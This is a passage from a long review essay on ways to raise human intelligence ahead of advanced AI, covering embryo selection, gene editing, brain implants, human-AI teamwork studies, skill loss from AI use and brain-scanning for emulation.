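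Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares one such service, Nucleus Embryo, to the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, partly because intelligence has no major genetic markers. That objection is weak, since many tiny effects can still add up to a useful prediction. A better objection is that buyers have no good way to tell an honest score from a bad one. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be for use on embryos, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their products.

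The scores also work less well for families of non-European ancestry, because researchers built them mostly from European DNA. Herasight's score keeps about two-thirds of its strength in African Americans. Choosing by score can also mean passing over the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026) compared the two methods using breast cancer scores. It found modest differences between embryos and advised against routinely choosing by score alone.

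### Stronger methods

Selecting the best of a thousand embryos would raise IQ only about twice as much as selecting the best of ten. A gain of 50 points would therefore require a method other than selecting from a larger batch.

If laboratories could grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells, a woman could have hundreds of eggs without surgery. A laboratory would turn skin or blood cells back into stem cells, then guide them through the stages that normally take place in an ovary or testis. The last of these is meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves each egg or sperm with one set. Researchers in Japan reported in 2016 that they had grown mouse eggs this way and bred pups from them. Work on human cells has gone more slowly. One group tried several published recipes for starting meiosis in human stem cells, and none worked. In 2026 Jonathan Anomaly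 of Herasight still described lab-grown eggs and sperm as a priority for the future, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

The greater attraction of such cells is that a laboratory could use them for several rounds of selection. In *Iterated embryo selection*, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, technicians would choose the best embryos, make eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine those into new embryos and choose again. This would fit several generations of breeding into a fraction of one childhood. In *Meiosis is all you need*, Metacelsus proposes leaving out the embryos. Technicians would put cells through meiosis in a dish, read the DNA of the resulting cells and fuse the best ones to start the next round. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could move a score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly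 $100,000, once someone works out how to make the cells divide that way and keep growing. Choosing the best of ten embryos moves the score by about 1.1 standard deviations. At that rate, a gain of ten standard deviations would take more than nine rounds, even if the useful variation never ran out.

Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the parents' best chromosomes. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and normally passes on a random mixture. If a laboratory could always pick the better version of each, the child's genetic score would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the couple's average. This rough calculation ignores the sex chromosomes and any shuffling within a chromosome. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variation in intelligence, the gain would be 18 or 19 IQ points. Drawing on several donors would increase the gain. A couple who wanted two children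 no more alike than ordinary siblings would still get at least half the benefit.

Researchers have already moved chromosomes between human cells. *Chromosome identification methods* cites a 2025 *Science* paper by Gianluca Petris and colleagues on transferring human chromosomes and eliminating unwanted ones. Assembling a whole chosen set is much harder, and Benson-Tilsen says every specific plan he has seen has major gaps. Chromosomes are too small to push around with ordinary instruments, sorting machines would probably break them, and the DNA in sperm is so tightly packed that it is hard to reach.

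CRISPR gene-editing tools can cut DNA at a chosen place or replace a single letter, and by 2019 children had been born from edited embryos. Raising intelligence would take far more edits than changing a single gene. Even if every variant added half an IQ point, a 50-point gain would take 100 edits, and most variants add less. Researchers also often can't tell which of about five neighbouring variants causes an effect and which merely tend to be inherited with it. Guessing would waste four edits in five, so the total could reach many hundreds. Selection avoids this problem because it acts on whole stretches of DNA, which include the causal variant.

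Editors would probably have to work in rounds, changing some DNA letters, growing the cells, reading their DNA to find undamaged ones and repeating the process. Cells pick up mutations as they grow in a dish, and conditions there can favour mutations that also promote cancer. With enough edits, this method would work better than selection, because it could add helpful variants that neither parent has. Anomaly, whose company sells selection services, thinks making many edits at once may be quite a few years away.

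### Would ten standard deviations give 50 points?

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that raising a polygenic score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 50 points. He assumes a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ and rounds its correlation with IQ down to one-third, so the gain is 3.3 standard deviations of 15 points each. The correlation is measured among strangers, though he acknowledges that only the causal part counts. Herasight's corrected figure would give 67 points and its uncorrected one 53. If the correlation of a 12 per cent score were a third lower within families, the gain would be about 35 points. Fifty is a fair middle estimate, provided that IQ keeps rising linearly with the score.

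Nobody can know whether it does, because no human has ever had such a score. About one person in 10²³ would be ten standard deviations above the mean by chance, and the highest score among everyone now alive is probably a little over six. Karavani and colleagues mention an exceptionally tall basketball player whose score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and height is much easier to predict than IQ.

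There is some reason to trust the linear model near the middle of the IQ range. Gusev, who does not support the embryo companies, points out that complicated models in which genes interact have not predicted traits better than simple sums. But people with ordinary genomes have a mixture of variants that raise and lower IQ, so their data would not reveal interactions that appear only when nearly all the variants point the same way. For example, hundreds of variants might each make the brain slightly larger or increase its energy use, which would be harmless individually but could be harmful in combination. Benson-Tilsen himself expects severe physical problems if anyone pushes IQ too far, though he can't say at what point they would start.

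His larger goal depends even more on the assumption that IQ rises linearly with selection. An average couple's child would reach an IQ of about 150 with ten standard deviations of selection. Reaching his target of 205, which is seven standard deviations above the mean, would take 21 standard deviations of selection.

### Side effects of the same genes

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for IQ could also raise the risk of illness. Gusev lists a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, a much smaller one with anorexia, and one of −0.25 with conscientiousness. Karavani and colleagues cite similar trouble in animal breeding, with serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens after selection for production and growth.

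Herasight looked for such effects in American children aged nine and ten and found almost none. Children with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of ADHD and psychosis and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. This is good news, but the children were young, and the company counted symptoms rather than diagnoses and compared unrelated children. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* (2025) compared siblings and found that those with higher genetic scores for autism did slightly better on cognitive tests at 16, so the link with autism is probably real, though small. Some published correlations are probably too high because people tend to choose partners like themselves. *Family-GWAS* found that this had exaggerated the genetic overlap between 22 pairs of traits.

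Small genetic links between traits matter more when selection is strong. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational success could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, which would raise a 1 per cent risk to 1.4 per cent. A shift of ten standard deviations would be about nine times as large. Under the usual model, in which people fall ill once many small influences add up past a threshold, the same link would then raise the 1 per cent risk to about 13 per cent.

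Strong methods also give parents more room to protect against this. Benson-Tilsen calculates the trade-off for a laboratory that can move a genome by five standard deviations in total. With a score that correlates 0.4 with IQ, using the full amount to raise IQ gives 30 points. Aiming for 24 points instead leaves enough to improve three unrelated health traits by about half a standard deviation each. This works well for illnesses that geneticists can predict, but it doesn't protect against side effects that nobody has measured.

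### The chemical marks on DNA

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is turning a cell with the chosen genome into a healthy baby, rather than the scores or the editing. DNA carries chemical marks, such as methyl groups, which help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns, and an embryo needs both to develop normally. A skin cell or a laboratory stem cell has the wrong pattern, however good its genes are. Scientists know of more than a hundred differences between the marks of eggs and sperm, but not exactly which ones a healthy baby needs. When he wrote his survey in 2025, nobody knew how to correct all the marks in an ordinary cell.

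Cloning gives some idea of what happens when the marks are wrong. To make Dolly the sheep, scientists put the nuclei of 277 adult udder cells into emptied eggs. Only 29 grew far enough to transfer into ewes, and Dolly was the only lamb born. That failure rate would be unacceptable in humans, and Benson-Tilsen is more worried about marks that are good enough for a birth but not for a healthy child. Later work on cloning macaques found that the proteins packed around the DNA also affected success, so correcting the methyl groups might not be enough.

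The most promising ways around the problem use cells that already have the right marks. Chromosomes taken from natural sperm would have them, which is one reason Benson-Tilsen likes chromosome selection despite its difficulties. Another idea is to edit the stem cells that produce sperm and put them back into a testis, which would set the marks, but he expects the unedited cells to outcompete them. Growing eggs in pieces of ovary tissue might also work, if someone can keep the tissue alive long enough.

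He wants researchers to try the strong methods in animals first and thinks repeated editing and some forms of chromosome selection are nearly ready for mice. He also proposes a primate centre to check that the offspring are healthy. Scientists have not agreed on what would prove the methods safe for humans. Healthy monkeys would be good evidence that the marks were right, but they could not show whether a child whose score was ten standard deviations higher would be much cleverer. Only the first children could show that, and they would need 15 to 20 years to grow up before they could help.

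## Changing adult brains, implanting electrodes and thinking with AI

Parents can choose genes only for people who don't exist yet, so adults who want to think better have to change their brains, connect them to machines or use external tools. These routes appeal most to people who expect AGI soon, because a smarter adult could start work straight away.

### Gene editing and drugs for adults

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, GeneSmith and kman (2023) proposed editing the brain cells of living people. GeneSmith had earlier set the idea aside as impossible, but returned to it because AGI might arrive before children born through embryo selection grew up. The aim was to make alignment researchers smarter so that they could solve alignment.

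GeneSmith and kman would use a delivery method much like that of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines, which carry mRNA into cells inside tiny bubbles of fat called lipid nanoparticles. Cells use the vaccines' mRNA as instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. In this case, the mRNA would contain instructions for making a gene editor, and the nanoparticles would also carry the guide RNA that leads the editor to its target. GeneSmith and kman prefer newer editors to the original CRISPR tool, which cuts both strands of DNA, because cells often repair such breaks badly. A base editor chemically changes one DNA letter. A prime editor cuts a single strand and adds new letters, using part of the guide RNA as a template.

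Reaching enough cells would be hard. A brain has about 200 billion cells, and an injection into the brain would mostly edit those near the needle. GeneSmith and kman would therefore inject the particles into a vein and let the blood spread them. But the liver traps most such particles, and the rest have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain. One laboratory got particles across by attaching a protein fragment that binds to a receptor in the barrier.

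Even successful delivery would lose most of the benefit. GeneSmith and kman assume that an average brain cell would receive half of the intended edits, and that each edit would have half the effect it has in an embryo, because some genes do most of their work while the brain is developing. They also allow for variants the editors can't reach (10 per cent), variants too risky to touch (2 per cent) and the harm from stray edits (5 per cent). The share that remains is

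0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

or about a fifth of the gain from perfect edits in an embryo. With the genetic data of 2023, they thought edits to an embryo would add at most about 30 IQ points, so an adult would gain about 6.

The halving for development is a guess and may well be too generous. Children's brains form long-range connections and prune the ones they don't use, and editing a gene at 40 doesn't repeat that process. Polygenic scores can't be used to measure how much of a variant's effect depends on childhood development, because everyone in the data carried their variants from conception. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that many genes are no longer active in adults and that some damage has already built up. He puts the ceiling at 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls that optimistic.

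GeneSmith and kman are more hopeful. They estimate that 2,500 edits, chosen with data from three million people, could add over 100 points to an adult's IQ. Their arithmetic implies that the same edits, made perfectly in an embryo, would add nearly 480 points. They accept that a model which simply adds up the effects of variants must fail at some point, and it seems likely to fail long before 480 points.

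By 2023, laboratories had demonstrated many parts of the gene-editing method separately. Convincing evidence that the whole method works would start with hundreds of accurate edits in a live animal's brain, followed by signs that the animal learned better. Research on Huntington's disease may solve part of the delivery problem, since it also requires getting gene editors into brain cells, but that disease is caused by a single gene. Benson-Tilsen has more hope for reproductive methods. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*, he gives them a full section and other approaches only subsections, though he admits that reproductive methods can't help anyone now alive.

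His earlier survey mentions two more biological routes for adults. Signalling molecules might restore a childlike ability to learn, or surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. Both are speculative, because the brain may have permanently lost the necessary connections after childhood, and nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality.

Existing drugs do far less. In trials, stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate have generally improved healthy adults' attention and memory by only a fraction of a standard deviation. Results for magnetic and electrical brain stimulation have been inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen doubts that either could produce geniuses. He thinks stimulation might remove inhibitions but probably wouldn't improve on the best thinking people sometimes do without it. He also expects little because of Algernon's law, a version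 of the evolutionary objection that Bostrom and Ord considered: if a simple change made people smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already.

### Brain-computer interfaces today

An implant reads the brain by recording the electrical activity of neurons near its electrodes. To decode the recording, software learns which patterns go with which intended movements and turns those patterns into commands for a computer. Writing to the brain, in which electrodes stimulate neurons, is less advanced. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, all the patients remained legally blind.

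The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain and connects them to a device in the skull. Vance's *The Merge* describes how the implant's first user, Noland Arbaugh, became able to move a cursor with his mind. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company had more than 30 participants by November 2026, when US regulators let it start a trial for people with ALS, a disease that causes worsening paralysis. If the trial succeeds, Neuralink could use the results to seek permission to sell the implant.

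Neuralink has grown more slowly than it planned. It told investors it would have 117 users by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, but had implanted only 19 people by the end of 2025. Seven of them had surgery in London in the last three months of that year, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Musk has announced high-volume production. The head of INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, a rival company, told The Debrief that this would realistically mean hundreds of implants a year at first, rising to the low thousands.

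Each Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes. Some threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, leaving 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes working, and the second patient had 39 per cent working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. After the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which draws on a company report from January 2026. In that report, Neuralink also said it had recorded no serious harm from the device. Mehta (2026), in *Neuralink Has 1,024 Electrodes and 21 Patients*, notes that Neuralink has more patients than the two rivals he compares it with but has published the least data.

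One of those rivals, Synchron, uses only 16 electrodes and has a peer-reviewed safety record. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two paralysed people in the BrainGate research programme typed at up to 22 words per minute. Paradromics has measured over 200 bits per second on its own benchmark, far more than any Neuralink user has achieved. But the benchmark measures how much information the device can decode from the brain, and the company says the result won't carry over directly to practical uses.

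### Would merging with AI help people keep up?

Musk wants people to become "symbiotic with AI", and thinks a slow connection prevents this. "You just can’t communicate through your fingers," he has said. Altman, who co-founded Merge Labs, argues instead that humans and machines will clash if both want to be dominant, so it would be better for them to be on one team. A device could support Altman's hope without being fast, but Musk's argument works only if people think much faster than they can type or speak.

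Zheng and Meister examined that assumption by collecting measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it. They count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore how hard a typist hits the keys, which doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

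Finger movement could be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second (65 ÷ 5.5). Solving it took a little longer than studying it. If movement were the main limit, it would probably have taken much longer to solve.

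The table compares these rates with those of implants. The figures for typing through an implant also use the estimate of one bit per character.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with earlier implants, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Typing with a BrainGate implant (22 words per minute) | about 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Typing with a Neuralink implant (40 words per minute) | about 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
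| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant (several users) | 8 to 10, with one user above 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Moving a cursor with an ordinary mouse | 8 to 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking | 39 | Zheng and Meister |

Zheng and Meister think people feel faster than they are because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistake this for being able to do them all at once. They call this "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which is slow enough for a telephone to handle. Neuralink's results fit this prediction so far, since its best users are about as fast as people using a mouse. But this is weak evidence, because it may be hard to move a cursor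 to a target much faster by any means.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is inexact, as the figures for reading and speech show, and it comes entirely from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, therefore leaves open the possibility of a faster, unmeasured inner stream of plans or meanings. But nobody has shown that such a stream exists, and even 50 bits per second would be only a fivefold gain on typing. Dictating to a computer already provides much of that gain.

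Jiang adds that more electrodes wouldn't remove the need for users to choose and confirm the words they mean to say, because a better implant might also detect words they are reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. Prediction can reduce the number of choices, as it does on a phone keyboard. An AI system that skipped the confirmation would respond faster, but it would be acting on thoughts its user might have rejected.

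Jiang also doubts that skills can be written into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so another person couldn't acquire it simply by receiving a copy of the pianist's brain activity. Stimulation might speed up practice but probably couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to write into the brain.

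Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, accepts that human decisions are slow but defends implants that handle much more data. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a licence plate of only a few characters. He adds that a blind person may want to see a child's face, not hear a description of it. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that an implant would help anyone keep up with AI.

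A low communication rate wouldn't necessarily stop people from directing AI. At 10 bits per second, a person could send about 58,000 words of instructions in an eight-hour day, which is more than most managers need. A faster connection wouldn't help people judge the AI's work.

Benson-Tilsen's idea for electrodes avoids this objection because he wants to use them to connect parts of the brain to each other, so the rate at which a person speaks or types doesn't limit the plan. Long-range nerve fibres take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests to him that fast internal communication matters for intelligence, and wires might add more of it. Programmers don't know how to write code that would improve a brain's thinking, but neurons might learn to use new connections on their own.

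Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major gain in problem-solving would need more than a million connections, while current brain implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would have to increase about a thousandfold. Linking two people's brains might need a hundred times fewer connections, but he isn't sure it would help much with hard philosophical problems. Nobody has tested whether extra connections make a healthy person smarter.

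Adding electrodes also does damage, because current ones kill more neurons than they record from. On 17 November 2026, the US granted Neuralink a patent on one possible solution. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons grown outside the body that would be laid on the surface of the brain and grow into it. A device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. This might allow many more connections with less damage, but a patent doesn't show that the method works.

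### What people add to a better AI

Using AI as an outside tool needs no surgery, and researchers have tested it far more than any implant. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the human-AI team did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

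The same researchers had found much the same pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that earlier work, teams did 0.46 better than the human when the human was the better partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

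Chess went through a similar change. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and for years people cited this as proof that a human with a machine beats either alone. As chess programs improved, the human partner had less and less to add.

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians looking for disease in chest X-rays or for melanoma. The score was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians without it, but lower than the AI alone. With basic AI support for melanoma, clinicians scored 0.084 higher than they did unaided and 0.021 lower than the AI.

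Some teams of people and AI do better than either does alone. Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67 per cent of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89 per cent, and the two together solved 31.11 per cent. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams with access to AI answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly, while people alone answered just over a third correctly. Someone who always knew which AI to trust would have got only about three-quarters right, so the people must sometimes have found the right answer when every AI was wrong.

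These successes came where people knew or could do something the AI couldn't. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that a person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never make the team less accurate than either partner alone, and would make it more accurate than both unless the AI's evidence already contained everything in hers. Real people give the AI too little weight, and they treat its opinion as independent of theirs when both may rest on the same evidence. Because of the second mistake, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

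As an AI becomes more accurate, a person has fewer chances to correct it. Suppose an AI answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions out of 100, and the person will be right on only 4 of those. If she could identify those four, the team would get 99 right. If she overruled the AI in a random half of the disagreements, the team would average 87.5. With an AI that is 99 per cent accurate, she would be right in fewer than one disagreement in 25. She would also have to recognise when she was right, so *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) considers how well each partner's confidence tracks its accuracy and how closely their errors match.

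Extra information helps only if people use it well. In some of the chest X-ray settings, clinicians also had the patient's history. The AI still did better than they did in those settings. Its lead was somewhat smaller than in the others, but that difference was within the margin of error. Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having both judge the same case. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

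All these studies use tasks with a measurable result, so they can't show how much people add when they decide what AI should be trying to do. People may also want a human to have the final say, even if the results are slightly worse, to avoid giving up control. That is a reason for human oversight, but it doesn't mean the overseer is keeping up with the AI.

### Losing the ability to check

Regular use of AI could also weaken the skills people need to supervise it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first experiment, participants worked on twelve fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 and the rest had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these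 and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, since AI could have helped some of them pass the threshold. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71 per cent and those who never had it solving 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been chance. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

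Programmers showed a similar loss of skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI, and wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging, which people need to find mistakes in an AI's code when overseeing its work.

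Both experiments involved short sessions with new or simple tasks, so they don't show that experts lose skills over years. The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that after doctors began using AI, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain the drop. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several studies in which people did better work while they had generative AI, but did no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it.

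How people use AI may affect their skills more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more on logic puzzles when asking for help cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. How much they still reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. Human overseers may therefore need to keep doing some of the work unaided, even when an AI could do it faster and better.

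## Scanning a human brain

Whole brain emulation would run a mind as software, whereas genetic enhancement, drugs, implants and AI tools all leave people thinking with biological brains. Emulation has to begin with a scan of one particular brain, and every known scanning method that captures enough detail destroys the brain.

The scan has to produce a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between neurons at a synapse, where one signals to another, is only 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Scanners for living people are far coarser. The sharpest MRI machines resolve a little under half a millimetre, so each measurement blends the activity of hundreds to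 thousands of neurons. Light microscopes can pick out single living cells, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light.

In their State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three tasks: recording the activity of living neurons, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and building a model that fits both. They find large advances in all three since Sandberg and Bostrom's plan of 2008, but expect mapping to advance faster than recording as brains get bigger, because more microscopes can be added to map dead tissue over time, whereas recording requires a living animal. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a worm that has only 300. The report therefore recommends learning from small animals how a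 neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, then applying those lessons to brains too large to record. For a human brain, nearly all the data the model needs would have to come from dead tissue.

### Preserving, cutting and imaging the tissue

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing, so it has to be preserved before imaging. Laboratories pump chemical fixatives through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, to stabilise the tissue, and then remove the brain. A human volunteer would need much the same treatment at death or very soon after. Imaging can then take as long as necessary, and in principle a well-preserved brain could be stored until microscopes are cheaper. But a fixative might keep the wiring intact and still lose some molecule that later proves necessary for modelling the brain.

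Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light and can resolve details of a few nanometres. The tissue has to be very thin, so machines cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, or repeatedly shave the surface off a block and photograph each new face. One cubic millimetre makes about 33,000 slices. The fastest microscopes split the beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including stoppages.

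Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians embed it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue evenly in all directions. After a 16-fold expansion, two details that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. A whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres. In 2025 researchers used a method called LICONN, which expands tissue 16-fold, to reconstruct a piece of mouse cortex at a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours.

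### Tracing the neurons

Software then follows each neuron from image to image. A fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and one mistake can break a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour. People have to find and correct these mistakes, a job researchers call proofreading. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts proofreading time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The fly figure fits UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, which reports 33 person-years of proofreading. Spread over about 140,000 neurons, that is roughly 28 minutes each.

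In 2023, proofreading looked like the main obstacle to producing a mouse connectome. *Scaling up connectomics*, a study that year by the British charitable foundation Wellcome, estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. Schons reports the cost as $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that works on the problem, put proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost, though the figures it lists work out at 86 to 95 per cent.

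AI has since sharply reduced the need for human proofreading. Google Research trained a tool called PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result looks like a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,250. Zanichelli and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the latest methods make it affordable to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain.

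E11 Bio tries to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins to the neurons of a living mouse, and different neurons make different combinations. Coloured antibodies then reveal each neuron's combination, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. Eighteen proteins allow about 262,000 combinations, so a human brain would have to reuse each one more than 300,000 times, though neurons close together would usually differ. A more serious problem is that the viruses must reach the neurons while they are alive, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan.

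A newer method, Connectome-seq, avoids tracing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how researchers gave mouse neurons RNA barcodes that travel to the synapses, then cut out the synapses and read which barcodes were together. They mapped more than 1,000 neurons this way. The method should be much cheaper than imaging, but it also needs living neurons, and a list of connected pairs leaves out the neurons' shapes and most of their molecules.

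### Finding the molecules

The missing molecules matter because they help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope, which shows shapes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, says researchers can tag only one or two proteins in each slice. In expanded tissue, antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes can label four to six proteins in one imaging pass and about 20 over several rounds.

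Nobody knows how many proteins a model of a human brain would need. Schons says it could be hundreds. At five per pass, 200 proteins would take 40 passes, and imaging time would rise in proportion.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A few nanometres across, about 30 in depth | About 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth |
| Voxels per second, per microscope | 100 to 200 million | 17 million at that resolution |
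| Price of a microscope | $0.5 million to $10 million | About $175,000 to a few hundred thousand dollars |
| Proteins it can identify | One or two per slice | Four to six per pass, about 20 over several rounds |

### The maps so far

Scientists published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its 300 neurons by hand with coloured markers on photographic prints, and combined images from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually. The first connectome of a complete adult fruit fly brain, published in 2024, was built from 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

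Two larger fly maps followed in 2026. In June, a team led by Harvard and Princeton researchers published a map that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports. In September, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other institutions released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. That map took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Google also used generative AI to smooth the seams between pieces of tissue, as IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* explains. This makes tracing easier, but anyone copying a particular person would want to check that the software hadn't added false connections there.

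Zebrafish larvae will probably be the first vertebrates with a complete connectome. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains and were still proofreading in 2025. The largest maps of mammalian brains cover about a cubic millimetre. One of them, a map of mouse visual cortex published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is especially useful because scientists first recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched video clips (Princeton University, 2025). But software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of the neurons.

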